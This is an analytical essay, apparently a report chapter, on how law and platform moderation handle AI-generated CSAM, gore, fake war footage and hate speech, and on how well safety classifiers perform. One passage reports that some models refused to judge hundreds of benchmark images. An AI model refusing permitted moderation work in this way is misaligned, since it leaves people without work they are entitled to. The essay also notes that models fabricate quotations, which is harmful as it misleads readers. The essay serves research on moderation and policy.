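England and Wales took a different approach in 1994, when Parliament amended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to cover "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. If the predominant impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats the image as showing a child, even if some physical characteristics are an adult's. Possession is an offence too. An English prosecutor therefore doesn't have to prove that any child exists, and the government's concession in *Anderegg* would have made no difference there.

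A ban based on appearance is much easier to enforce, and its basic rule didn't have to change to cover generated images. But it needs a justification other than harm to the child in the picture, because that child may not exist.

### Reasons that need no depicted victim

One possible argument still relies on a real victim, but the abuse is in the model's training data. Researchers have found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators, and Pfefferkorn reports some evidence that offenders have retrained models on photographs of known victims. She sees two ways to connect this with *Ferber*. Training on the photographs continues their circulation, which harms the children again, and a trade in training data could motivate people to produce more such images. Judge Lee raises the second possibility in a concurrence, but the government had not argued it and the record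 contained too little evidence to assess it.

The argument that training data links a model's output to real abuse is strong when somebody deliberately trains the model on abuse imagery. It is weaker when a developer unknowingly collects such images among a huge number of others, because nobody has paid an abuser and the output may resemble no child in the data. The argument is also too broad, since it applies equally to a landscape generated by the same model. And moderators can't tell from a picture what the model was trained on, so a platform could hardly apply a rule based on training data.

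In *Anderegg*, the government focused on what happens after somebody makes an image, arguing that offenders could use the images to groom children. The court accepted that abusers do use obscene images this way, but followed *Ashcroft*, which had held that the government can't ban speech fit for adults because it might reach children. That reasoning fits a little less well here, because adults may not freely trade obscene material. But a law against showing such images to children deals with grooming more directly, and Anderegg still faces a charge of transferring them to a minor.

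The government also argued that generated images could normalise abuse and so endanger real children. In *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court had required a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" than the government could show in 2002, and the Seventh Circuit found that prosecutors had merely repeated their old argument. The judges looked at some of the research and found it inconclusive. A 2021 study by the U.S. Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside their offence. This shows that the two often occur together among people who were caught, but not that one causes the other. The Commission reported in 2012 that most research suggested viewing the material does not cause people to commit sex offences in the absence of other risk factors. Better evidence could change the answer on this point, but it would have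 to concern generated images in particular.

The government argued that banning virtual images would help shrink the market for real ones. The Supreme Court called this "somewhat implausible" in 2002, reasoning that few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children if they could use computer images instead. Generators now make that substitution far easier. But if models need real abuse imagery for training, demand for generated images could increase demand for real ones, which is why Judge Lee thought the question might need to be reconsidered.

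The burden on investigators seems the best of these reasons. If they can't tell which children are real, they may search for one who doesn't exist while a real child waits for help. Offenders may also disguise photographs of real abuse to look computer-generated. In *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. The Seventh Circuit considered itself bound by that holding, but its answer mostly addressed the difficulty of proving in court that a child is real. Time lost before trial is a somewhat different problem, which the court mentioned but didn't answer separately. On this view, the main purpose of banning generated images is still to protect real children, by preserving investigators' ability to find them.

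### What platforms do instead

Federal law requires American platforms to report "apparent" violations of the CSAM statutes to NCMEC. The duty doesn't extend to the separate obscenity statute, but a realistic generated image will often appear to violate the CSAM statutes. Platforms risk prosecution and fines if they fail to report real abuse, and are mostly immune if they report something that turns out to be lawful. As Pfefferkorn points out, they therefore have every reason to report both kinds and let NCMEC and the police determine which is which. Platforms largely decide what to remove and report by how an image looks, although the courts have rejected a general ban on that basis.

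### Matching known files

Most online services look for CSAM by comparing the fingerprints of uploaded files against a database of confirmed CSAM, according to Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*. Platforms use the same method against terrorist propaganda. The match is approximate, so resizing or recompressing a file doesn't hide it.

As with generated propaganda, a newly generated image has no entry in the database. A new photograph has no entry either, but most of the circulating material was old and new material appeared slowly. A generator can produce any number of new images. Matching is still useful for finding copies of an image that somebody has already identified.

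A classifier can score unfamiliar images, but its score provides less information than a match to an entry for a known victim. A match means that someone has already examined the picture and established that the child is real. A score indicates only that the new image resembles the classifier's training examples, so it can't show whether there is a child to rescue.

### Age without a birth date

A photographed person has an age, even if nobody looking at the picture knows it. Investigators can identify her and check her birth certificate. If two moderators disagree about whether she is 17 or 19, at least one of them is wrong. A wholly invented person has no birth date, so moderators can be right or wrong only about how old she looks.

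Rules on generated imagery therefore rely on apparent age. Under the American definition, an image is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor, while the English rule depends on the predominant impression the image gives. Both tests work well for a figure who is obviously a small child but become unreliable near 18, where viewers disagree and American obscenity law is also less certain. The Eleventh Circuit has acknowledged a "very narrow" class of virtual depictions of older teenagers that the First Amendment might protect. Saved prompts may show what age the maker asked for, but a platform that receives only the finished image doesn't have them.

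Pfefferkorn mentions a training document, reported by the press in 2022, in which Meta told moderators to "err on the side of an adult" when they were unsure of someone's age. With photographs, this protects real adults who look young from a false accusation, at the risk of missing real children. If an image is wholly invented, there is no such adult to protect, so assuming the person shown is a child does much less harm, but the moderator must first know that the image is invented.

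### What the reports count

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* records 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing more than 61.8 million images, videos and other files. The number of reports that NCMEC links to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but most of these are not reports of generated abuse imagery.

Of the 1.5 million reports, 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI services and concerned possible CSAM in AI training datasets. None of Amazon's reports contained information that investigators could act on. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that all of Amazon's roughly 380,000 reports from the first half of the year were matches to known CSAM of real victims. Amazon said none concerned AI-generated material. An NCMEC executive called the volume "really an outlier" in an interview quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child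 sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026).

Outside Amazon's submissions, NCMEC counted more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data, more than 30,000 of users uploading a file to try to generate CSAM, and just over 7,000 of users generating or possessing it. The last group is about 0.5% of all AI-related reports. One report can contain many files, and platforms can report only what they detect, so this figure isn't an estimate of how many generated images exist.

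Part of the confusion comes from the reporting form. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* explains that a single "Generative AI" checkbox can refer to old photographs in a training set, a newly generated image, or a text prompt with no image at all. A real child was abused in the first case, but may not have been in the other two.

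## The assumption that the scene could have been photographed

A photograph of a wound implies that somebody was wounded. Film sets and fake blood were exceptions, but a convincing fake took money and skill, so moderators could usually ignore the possibility. An image generator can make the same picture in seconds without anyone being photographed. It can also draw anatomically impossible injuries, or a massacre in the style of an oil painting.

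American courts had to decide whether child abuse imagery made without a real child belongs in the same category as imagery of real abuse. A similar question arises for gore, animal cruelty, dangerous stunts and fake news footage. The answer depends on the category, because people infer something different from a photograph in each.

### What people infer from a photograph

Platforms have at least two reasons to restrict graphic violence. Gore upsets viewers, and sharing a picture of someone's mutilated body wrongs that person and their family. Only the second reason requires a real victim, though realism affects how upsetting the gore is. Most people find a severed hand more disturbing if they think it belonged to someone, but many would rather not see a fake one either.

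The case against animal cruelty content depends more heavily on the recording being real. A video of someone burning a cat proves that a cat suffered, and if the person did it for an audience, every view rewards them. The argument resembles the one the Supreme Court made about the market for CSAM in *Ferber*. Most of it no longer applies if a model generated the video and there was no cat.

A generated video of a dangerous act can be worse than a real one. Real footage of a man jumping from a roof into a swimming pool shows at least that one person did it and lived. A generated video can show him landing on concrete and walking away unhurt. A teenager who copies him has worse information than one who copies the real stunt. The risk is greatest when the stunt looks possible but isn't, since people won't try to copy one that is obviously impossible.

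The harm in misleading media comes from the viewer's belief that a camera recorded the scene, so rules on it tend to depend on how real the content looks. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* (2024) requires disclosure of AI content that a viewer "could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene, or event". It exempts content that is "clearly unrealistic". AI Business' *YouTube Requires Users to Label AI-Generated Content* gives the example of someone riding a unicorn through a fantasy world.

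Realism is a sensible test for deception, but people don't agree very well on what looks real. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had eight annotators rate 1,500 generated images for five kinds of harm and for how easily someone could mistake them for photographs. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.85 for violence and gore but only 0.46 for realism. Moderators would therefore find it harder to apply a rule that covers only realistic gore than one that covers all gore.

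### Impossible wounds, missing animals and oil paint

Suppose a generator draws a smiling man whose ribcage hangs open. The picture has no victim and nobody will think it happened, but it is still disgusting. Giakoumoglou and colleagues told their annotators to consider how graphic an image was and whether it seemed intended to depict or promote the harm, so the annotators could rate this picture as both extreme gore and completely unrealistic. That is the right result if a rule against gore exists to spare viewers a shock, but if the rule exists to protect victims' dignity, the picture doesn't belong in the category at all.

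A generated picture of a wound also has no real event behind it. When a photograph shows a man with cuts on his arm, there is a fact about who made them, even if the moderator can't find it out. Giakoumoglou and colleagues asked image models for pictures of self-harm, and annotators found violence in 71.9% of the results but self-harm in only 34.5%. The models often drew the injury without showing that the injured person had caused it. Nothing outside such a picture can establish who did, so a moderator can judge only what the picture suggests.

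Suppose a moderator reviews a photorealistic video of a man beating a dog, where neither the man nor the dog exists. The main reason for the rule is gone, but she doesn't know that. Leaving up a real video by mistake may reward the person who made it, which is worse than depriving a user of a fake video of a dog being hurt. Removing both seems right, and Meta makes the same trade-off when it removes nude images of invented people to protect real ones.

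The assumption also affects exceptions to the rule. A platform might allow campaigners to post undercover footage from a slaughterhouse because the public has an interest in what happens there. A generated exposé is not evidence of what happens there, however realistic it looks. It could still illustrate a campaign, but it would need the same defence as a drawing. A moderator who treats generated footage as if a camera had recorded it can therefore wrongly remove it as cruelty or wrongly excuse it as journalism.

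Violence in the style of an oil painting is the hardest of these cases to classify, although painters have depicted beheadings for centuries. Viewers don't mistake the image for a record of an event, and the style softens the shock. But if a platform objects to gore for glorifying killing, a heroic painting of a massacre may be worse than a blurry photograph of one. The style doesn't determine how to classify the image unless the policy specifies the harm it is meant to prevent.

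### A news scene that never occurred

On 15 June 2025, two days into a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source posted a video of wrecked buildings and smoke. Text over the 23-second clip read "Live now" and named Haifa, a city in northern Israel. Missiles were falling on Haifa around that time, but no camera had recorded this scene. The poster was in the Philippines, the page had 161,000 followers, and the video got more than 700,000 views.

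The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* describes how Meta missed the video. Six users reported it nine times in total, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritise it for human review. A misinformation classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but they never reviewed it. The news agency AFP had already identified a very similar TikTok video as AI-generated. Meta applies fact-checkers' ratings only to identical and near-identical posts, and the Board suspected that the text added to this video kept it from matching.

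Two of Meta's rules could have applied to the video. The misinformation policy removes false claims that are likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) says the video did not break this policy. A separate provision allows Meta to label digitally created or altered content, if it is photorealistic video or images or realistic audio, when it creates a particularly high risk of deceiving the public about something important.

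Meta has three such labels. It can automatically add the mildest, "AI Info", to still images with the right metadata, but a video gets it only if the user discloses the use of AI. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply the other two, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI". Those teams didn't look at this video until the Board selected the case, and then decided it was too late for a label to matter.

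The Board agreed that Meta did not have to remove the video. It thought the clip had probably added to the distress of people it deceived, but saw no sign that it would lead to violence, and it has long held that misleading people is not enough reason by itself to restrict speech. But it found that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label. Some members considered even that inadequate, since the label does not reduce a post's distribution and only adds a warning for users who try to reshare it.

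The provision's definition clearly covered the video, which was photorealistic, deceptive and about a war. Meta lacked a fast way to find out that the scene had never happened. The Board pointed to unrealistic white birds that fly through the video, which should have made Meta look more closely, but better generators will produce more realistic birds. The video eventually came down because the Board asked Meta about the accounts behind the page, and Meta disabled three of them without anyone needing to analyse the footage. The grounds included misrepresented identity and artificially inflated engagement.

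Another example from the same war is harder to classify under the definition. Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack was real, but forensic analysts later judged the video to be probably AI-generated. Google's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, the current guidance for YouTube, requires creators to disclose "a realistic scene that didn't actually occur". The attack occurred, but the explosion on screen presumably didn't. A viewer who believes the video is right that the prison was attacked but may be wrong about what was hit and how badly. Such a video is a problem because it looks like evidence, and a rule about whether the scene "occurred" only partly covers that.

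### UnsafeBench

UnsafeBench, by Qu and colleagues, is the earliest thorough test of how image classifiers handle the shift from ordinary to AI-generated images. They turned the 11 DALL·E categories into 158 search terms and used them to search LAION-5B, a huge dataset of images from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images made mostly with Stable Diffusion. After removing duplicates, they had 12,932 images, 5,815 from LAION-5B and 7,117 from Lexica.

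Two of the researchers labelled every image as safe, unsafe or not applicable, and a third labelled the ones they disagreed on. They ended up with 6,098 safe images and 4,048 unsafe ones. They excluded the remaining 2,786, mainly because the images were too blurry to judge or contained unreadable text.

They then ran eight classifiers on the rest. Three were general vision-language models, which take an image and a written question: GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The other five were smaller, specialised tools. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 were trained on real-world images, and MultiHeaded only on generated ones. SD_Filter is the safety filter built into Stable Diffusion. Most of the specialised tools covered only some of the categories. The table gives F1 scores for the most relevant comparisons.

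| Classifier | Category | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | Sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | Sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4V | Sexual | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| MultiHeaded | Sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | Sexual | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| Q16 | Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| GPT-4V | Hate | 0.556 | 0.254 |
| GPT-4V | All 11 | 0.712 | 0.707 |

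On sexual content, the two tools trained on real-world images did worse on generated ones, and the tool trained on generated images did better on them. This is what one would expect if training data were the main cause. SD_Filter is harder to explain, because it did worse on generated images even though it was built to check them. Qu and colleagues don't list its training data, so its drop can't be attributed to training on photographs.

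GPT-4V's overall score hardly changed on generated images, but its F1 rose from 0.605 to 0.909 on political images and fell from 0.827 to 0.422 on deception and from 0.718 to 0.171 on spam. The other two vision-language models did better overall on generated images, LLaVA by a wide margin (0.426 to 0.634).

### The fall on hate

GPT-4V's score on hateful images fell by more than half, which looks like the clearest transfer failure in the whole study. It probably isn't one, because F1 also falls when harmful items are rarer. If r is a classifier's recall, f its false-positive rate and p the share of images that are hateful, then

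F1 = 2rp / (rp + p + f(1 − p))

Qu and colleagues report error rates for two classifiers on hate, with both sources combined. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless ones. Q16 missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%. If each classifier made errors at the same rate on both sources, one can solve the formula for p:

- GPT-4V's scores imply that about 26% of the web images and 8% of the generated images were hateful.
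- Q16's scores imply about 26% and 6%.

These two classifiers make very different mistakes, yet their results imply almost the same shares of hateful images. The simplest explanation is that the gallery search turned up far fewer hateful images, and that a classifier with so many false alarms scores much worse when there are few to find. The other three classifiers that cover hate also scored lower on the generated images, including MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images. This explanation is an inference from combined error rates, so there may also be some real loss of accuracy. But the drop from 0.556 to 0.254 is not proof that GPT-4V is poor at detecting hate in generated images.

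The mix of images doesn't explain the results for sexual content, because it would have tended to make all of the classifiers perform worse together. MultiHeaded and LLaVA improved on the same images on which NudeNet and NSFW_Detector got worse, so some of the classifiers must really have been making different errors.

### Paintings and grids

Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by visual similarity to find out why classifiers got them wrong. Many of the generated images showed nudity or fighting in an artistic style, and classifiers passed them as safe. Others were grids, single images made up of four or nine small pictures.

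They then tested both features directly. They picked 20 realistic sexual and 20 realistic violent images from the web collection, all of which the relevant classifiers had identified correctly. They made six versions of each image "in the style of oil painting", at increasing strength, and three grids (2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4). Restyling sometimes changed what a picture showed, so they checked the results by hand and kept only 17 originals and their 153 variants. As the style got stronger and the grids got larger, NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally classified fewer of the images correctly.

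This is good evidence that style and layout can cause errors, since the content stayed roughly the same. But seventeen originals is a small number to divide among three classifiers and two kinds of content. The classifiers had also classified every original correctly, so their accuracy could only stay the same or fall, and almost any alteration might have produced some errors. A change unrelated to AI, such as heavy cropping, would have been a useful control.

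Oil paintings and contact sheets existed long before image generators, and a classifier that misses a generated painting of a nude would probably miss one by Titian as well. If so, much of the gap in UnsafeBench is between photographs and other pictures, and the use of AI matters mainly because the people who posted to Lexica liked fantasy art. A generator that produces convincing photographs might cause fewer of these errors.

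Qu and colleagues did find other differences. The generated images were noisier and more complex by several statistical measures, and most classifiers were less confident about them. When the researchers added tiny changes designed to fool a classifier, six of the seven classifiers they could test were fooled more often on generated images than on web images, with a gap of up to ten percentage points.

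### Errors of the classifier and errors of the category

A grid is the easy case because four violent pictures are clearly still unacceptable when someone puts them side by side, so a classifier that misses them is wrong. Q16 and GPT-4V were also wrong when they both passed 58 hateful images as safe, some of which showed well-known neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols. More training data or a better model can fix errors like these.

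Qu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is "an open question" whether unsafe content remains unsafe in an artistic form. For their benchmark, they judged every image by content and intention regardless of style. That is a reasonable choice, but Meta's nudity rule makes allowances for art, and under a rule like that some of the "errors" on painted nudes would be correct decisions. NudeNet's lower score on generated images therefore reflects both real mistakes and disagreements about policy, and the published figures don't separate them.

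Retraining can hide this problem. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on their own labelled images and raised its F1 on held-out UnsafeBench images to 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. On a separate set of 800 generated images, it scored 0.675 against GPT-4V's 0.577. So the classifiers were clearly missing something they could learn. But the new model also learned the researchers' view of oil paintings, and a platform with a different view would have to relabel the data.

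The researchers discarded the images they could not label, which were 2,031 of the 7,117 gallery images (29%) and 755 of the 5,815 web images (13%). The scores for generated images therefore cover only the pictures that people could judge. Some of the discarded images probably reflect the weaknesses of early generators, which were bad at writing text, and newer models would produce fewer of them. Others may have been pictures to which "safe" and "unsafe" didn't clearly apply. The paper doesn't say how many were of each kind.

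The annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47), and about as much on generated images (0.46) as on web images (0.49). Most of the vagueness was apparently in the 11 categories before anyone applied them to AI. Giakoumoglou and colleagues got much higher agreement on sexual content, gore and self-harm (0.80 to 0.85) and somewhat lower agreement on stereotypes and hate (0.62 and 0.61). Their annotators knew that every image was AI-generated and still agreed about gore. They were also all of Greek cultural background, which may have made agreement easier.

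When people agree on whether content fits a harm category and models don't, the category is probably not to blame. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to use three recent multimodal models to judge whether generated videos showed the harm that a prompt had asked for. The models were unanimous on only 62.29% of the videos, and sometimes missed harm that came from sound and picture together. Three human experts judged 32,592 videos and were unanimous on 96.26%. Both the experts and the models had a fairly narrow question to answer.

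### Whether the gap has closed

Large multimodal models never showed much of a general gap between real and generated content. GPT-4V scored almost the same on both in 2024, and results for video from that year were similar. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) tested models on real and generated clips under the same six categories. It made many of the generated clips from captions and screenshots of the real ones, so the two sets are easier to compare than those in UnsafeBench.

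GPT-4o's average accuracy was 43.4% on real clips and 44.8% on generated ones. The six other existing models tested on both sets also did slightly better on generated clips. SafeWatch-8B, which the researchers had trained on both kinds, scored 72.6% on real clips and 72.0% on generated ones. On violence, GPT-4o scored 48.1% on real clips and 63.8% on generated ones. One possible reason is that generated videos of fights show them in the middle of the frame, whereas phone footage often shows only part of the fight because something blocks the view.

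SafeWatch-8B's accuracy on abuse fell from 71.3% to 53.3%. Chen and colleagues blame the video generators, which could not depict complicated behaviour well enough for the abuse to be clear. That explanation is plausible for 2024. If it is right, accuracy on abuse should have risen as generators improved, even with no change to the classifier.

More recent tests use newer models but leave out the comparison with photographs. They can therefore show how good a classifier is on generated images, and not whether it would do better on a camera's output:

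- *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images. OpenAI's moderation service agreed with the labels 89.2% of the time, an older classifier called Unsafe Diffusion 73.5%, and Stable Diffusion's safety checker 59.0%.
- *RISE* (2026) used 582 generated images, of which 216 were sexually explicit. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reached an F1 of 0.79 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.73.
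- Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested ShieldGemma, Amazon Rekognition and OpenAI's moderation service on their generated images. The tools were usually right when they flagged something, but they missed a lot, especially stereotypes and hate.

The high agreement for OpenAI's service is compatible with its poor recall in the last of these tests, because agreement, like accuracy, can be high even when a tool misses many harmful images. The service also doesn't score wordless pictures for hate, whether a person or a model made them, which is a gap in coverage rather than a transfer failure. The low figure for Stable Diffusion's checker may have a similar cause, since it looks largely for sexual concepts.

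A newer or larger model is evidently not always a better moderator. Some current models refuse to judge images, a problem the older classifiers didn't have. In *RISE*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or failed to judge 261 of the 582 images, and GPT-4.1 refused 242. *RISE* excluded both models. Qu and colleagues had counted a refusal as a verdict of "unsafe", which would have given a usable score, and possibly a good one, to a model that hadn't judged the images. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered but found only 30% of the explicit images.

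A high score on UnsafeBench would no longer settle the matter either. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail model from the Chinese company Ant Group, lists UnsafeBench among the model's training sources. The training data correctly excludes the official test images, but a model trained on Lexica's fantasy art can't show how well a classifier copes with kinds of generated images it wasn't trained on.

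Good classifiers can still fail on unusual images. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Hate in Plain Sight* that models missed most hateful messages in generated optical illusions because they focused on fine detail and not the larger pattern. Such images are far from typical, so the result is weak evidence of everyday accuracy.

The evidence suggests that small classifiers trained on photographs lose accuracy on generated art, and that large multimodal models mostly don't, although they still make many errors. The evidence still lacks a repeat of UnsafeBench with current generators, current classifiers and the same share of harmful images from each source.

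### Telling whether it happened

A platform can apply some rules only if it knows whether a camera recorded the scene, such as rules that treat a real beating differently from a generated one or require labels on fake footage of a war. Even a classifier that recognises violence perfectly doesn't provide this information.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested this ability on wars, disasters and other emergencies. They collected 1,830 real clips and gave the first frame of each to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 continuations. In each generated clip, only the first frame came from a camera.

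Human reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators as generated, but only 52.9% of those from closed-source generators and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, which is also closed-source. All five reviewers judged 633 of the generated clips to be real. On a test built around those clips, Google's Gemini was right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and seven specialised detectors did no better than chance on average.

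Generated video is even harder to detect after it has been shared on social media. When Liang and colleagues simulated the effects of sharing, the proportion of generated clips caught by detectors fine-tuned for the task fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that still-image detectors trained only on innocuous pictures were worse at recognising explicit ones as generated. Adding more varied pictures from social media to the training data helped.

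A moderator who has only the clip often can't tell whether anyone was hurt. For gore and animal cruelty, a platform can avoid the problem by applying the same rule to anything that looks real, though this also removes some fiction. It can't do that with news footage, because real and fake videos of a burning city can look the same and the platform wants to keep the real ones. It has to rely on other evidence, such as the file's origin, the account that posted it and reports from people who were there.

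## The assumption that an author meant something

A sentence can be evidence of what its writer thinks or plans, and many harm categories rely on that. If someone writes that a neighbour ought to be shot, a moderator wants to know whether the statement is a threat, a joke or a line from a film. A language model can write the same words without anyone having meant them.

### Where rules ask about intention

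Under American law, liability for speech often depends on what the speaker had in mind. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) examines several such rules to see whether AI companies could be liable. To convict someone of making threats, prosecutors must show that the speaker was at least reckless about how others would take the words. Incitement requires both an intention to produce imminent lawless action and words likely to produce it. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Even a private person generally has to show negligence.

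Direct proof of intention is rare. Henderson and colleagues describe a 1997 case in which someone had used a manual for contract killers to kill three people. The manual's publisher had conceded that it intended to assist criminals, and the court remarked on how unusual that was.

Platforms ask less formal versions of the same question. Meta avoids it in some of its harassment rules by requiring a report from the target, which shows that an insult was unwelcome and not banter between friends.

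Definitions of hate speech differ on whether they require a hostile intention, and English law contains both kinds. Under the Public Order Act 1986, a person who uses threatening, abusive or insulting words commits an offence if they intend to stir up racial hatred or if racial hatred is likely to result. For religious hatred, the words must be threatening and the speaker must intend to stir up hatred. Even the racial offence depends partly on the speaker's state of mind, since people who didn't intend to stir up hatred have a defence if they didn't realise their words might be threatening, abusive or insulting.

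Perspective's definition is based on a comment's likely effect rather than its author's aim. Meta's rule on hateful conduct depends only partly on the author's intention. A dehumanising comparison breaks the rule whatever the motive, but the exceptions depend on what the author intended.

A definition based on likely effect is easier to apply to models, because words that nobody meant can still insult or frighten a reader. But it also catches innocent people. A woman who posts the abuse that a stranger shouted at her uses the same words as the stranger and differs only in her purpose.

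### One sentence in four cases

Take the sentence "Those people are vermin, and this town would be better off without them", written about an ethnic minority.

Suppose a man posts a hostile statement about a minority in a local Facebook group. Members of that minority now know that a neighbour holds this view, and they may reasonably worry about what he will do next and how many others agree.

Now suppose he asks a chatbot for a leaflet slogan against the minority, and it writes the sentence. The prompt shows that the hostility is his. Once he hands out the leaflet, the case is much like the Facebook post. But a teacher who wants an example of dehumanising language for a lesson could get the same output, and a classifier that sees only the output can't distinguish the two requests.

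In the third case, a user asks which part of town has the best schools, and the chatbot adds the sentence to its answer. The user didn't want it, and the developer presumably tried to prevent it. A definition that requires malevolent intent would not count this as hate speech, which is hard to accept if the user belongs to the minority.

Finally, a novelist asks the model for a villain's speech, and the speech includes the sentence. She means it to show what the character is like. Novelists have long written such lines, and the model's involvement changes little unless the "novel" is a pretext for getting the leaflet.

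| Case | Who may have meant it | Definition that requires hostile intention | Definition based on likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person posts it | The person | Hate speech, unless he is joking or quoting | Hate speech |
| A model writes it for a leaflet | The user | Hate speech by the user | Hate speech once it reaches readers |
| A model writes it unasked | Nobody | Not hate speech | Hate speech |
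| A model writes it for a villain | The novelist, as characterisation | Not hate speech | Usually not, unless someone posts the line alone |

Defamation cases vary similarly. Henderson and colleagues imagine four prompts that might each lead a model to write that a man called Brian Lee committed a crime. If the user asks what the model can tell them about Lee, or what crimes he has committed, a false accusation is probably a false statement of fact. If the user asks for a story about a robbery by someone of that name, the result is fiction, and only a user who passes it on as fact could be liable. Henderson and colleagues find it harder to classify a request for "factual support" for the argument that Lee committed a particular robbery, because the user may want fiction or may believe the accusation.

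### Whose intention it could be

Several people can have intentions about a single model output. Users choose the prompt and decide what to do with the result. Developers choose the training data and which behaviour to reward. Deployers, the companies that offer the model to the public in a product, write its standing instructions.

The developer, deployer and user of a model can intend different things. A deployer might instruct a chatbot to play a bigot for shock value, and so intend insults that neither the user nor the developer wanted. Developers can also be at fault. Henderson and colleagues mention a researcher who trained a model on hateful posts from the message board 4chan and had it post there automatically. He almost certainly expected its posts to be hateful too.

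People also attribute aims to the model itself, and assuming that a chatbot is trying to help the user is often a good way to predict what it will do. But this kind of aim is not much use for deciding what counts as hate speech, because it involves no contempt for anybody. The model that writes the leaflet slogan is, in this sense, trying to complete a request, and it would probably have written a slogan praising the minority if the user had asked for one.

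### Condemnation, quotation and satire

Exemptions tend to depend on intention more than prohibitions do, but some can still apply without it. The exemption for condemnation is one example, because condemnation is mostly visible in the text. If a paragraph repeats the vermin sentence and explains why it is dehumanising, the explanation helps the reader whether or not anyone sincerely disapproved while writing it.

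Platforms exempt quotation so that people can report and discuss what others have said. But according to Henderson and colleagues, models fill out false accusations with made-up quotations attributed to reputable publications. Since nobody said these things, quoting them only makes the accusations look respectable. Human writers invent quotations too, but a model can do it without intending to deceive, so a moderator can't rely on the text's apparent sincerity and has to check the source.

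Satire depends on a difference between what the text says and what its author thinks. A user who asks for a parody of a bigot supplies that difference, although later readers may miss it. If a model produces a bigoted rant unasked, there is no author whose real opinion contrasts with the rant. Calling the rant satire anyway would excuse almost any text that was exaggerated enough.

### Reclaimed slurs

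Some gay people call themselves and each other words that others use to insult them. Meta's exception for this depends on who is speaking. The speaker belongs to the group, is exposed to the same insult, and can use the word to express solidarity or defiance.

A model can't be an in-group speaker in this sense. It has no sexual orientation or ethnicity, and no one has shouted the slur at it in the street. If it writes "we" about gay people, that "we" doesn't include it. Training on a community's writing can teach a model how members use a slur, but it doesn't make the model a member. Even a perfect slur detector wouldn't help, because the missing fact is about the speaker.

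Suppose a gay user greets a chatbot with a reclaimed slur and the chatbot replies in kind. If he enjoys the reply, it does little harm, because he invited it, as he might from a straight friend. The chatbot would not have that excuse if it used the word with a user who had not invited it.

The exemption can still cover text that a model drafted. If a lesbian comedian asks for jokes in her own voice and then performs them, she is the speaker. A provider that blocks slurs in every output would block any of her jokes that use one. If it instead allows slurs for anyone who claims to belong to the group, it has no good way to check the claim. Platforms have the same difficulty with anonymous posters, although a posting history sometimes helps.

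### Three legal proposals

If a rule requires a guilty mind, there may be nobody to hold liable for what a model writes. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would solve this by applying objective standards to the people who design and deploy AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many kinds of liability depend on intention, and current AI programs don't have intentions as humans do.
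2. People could therefore escape liability by using a program in place of a human agent.
3. The best reason for requiring a culpable state of mind is to protect human liberty, because people who fear being punished for honest mistakes will keep quiet.
4. Programs have no such liberty, and they don't censor themselves out of fear.
5. The law should therefore presume that programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, or require reasonable care from the people responsible for them.

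For defamation, Ayres and Balkin compare a model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. Designers would have to choose training material carefully, test and filter the model, and keep updating it. A warning to users would not excuse poor design. Ordinary defamation law would still apply to users who publish an output. If someone designs a prompt to get damaging claims, true or false, about a public figure, Ayres and Balkin would treat that as actual malice.

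Step 4 is the weak point because the companies that run the programs fear lawsuits, even if the programs don't, and can respond by making models refuse to discuss real people. Ayres and Balkin anticipate an appeal to the rights of listeners, and reply that the law doesn't protect a malicious human liar just because somebody wants to listen. That is true, but the actual malice rule exists partly to serve the public's interest in open debate, and people also have that interest when they ask a chatbot questions. An objective standard may still be the better rule, but its supporters have to account for the true statements it would suppress.

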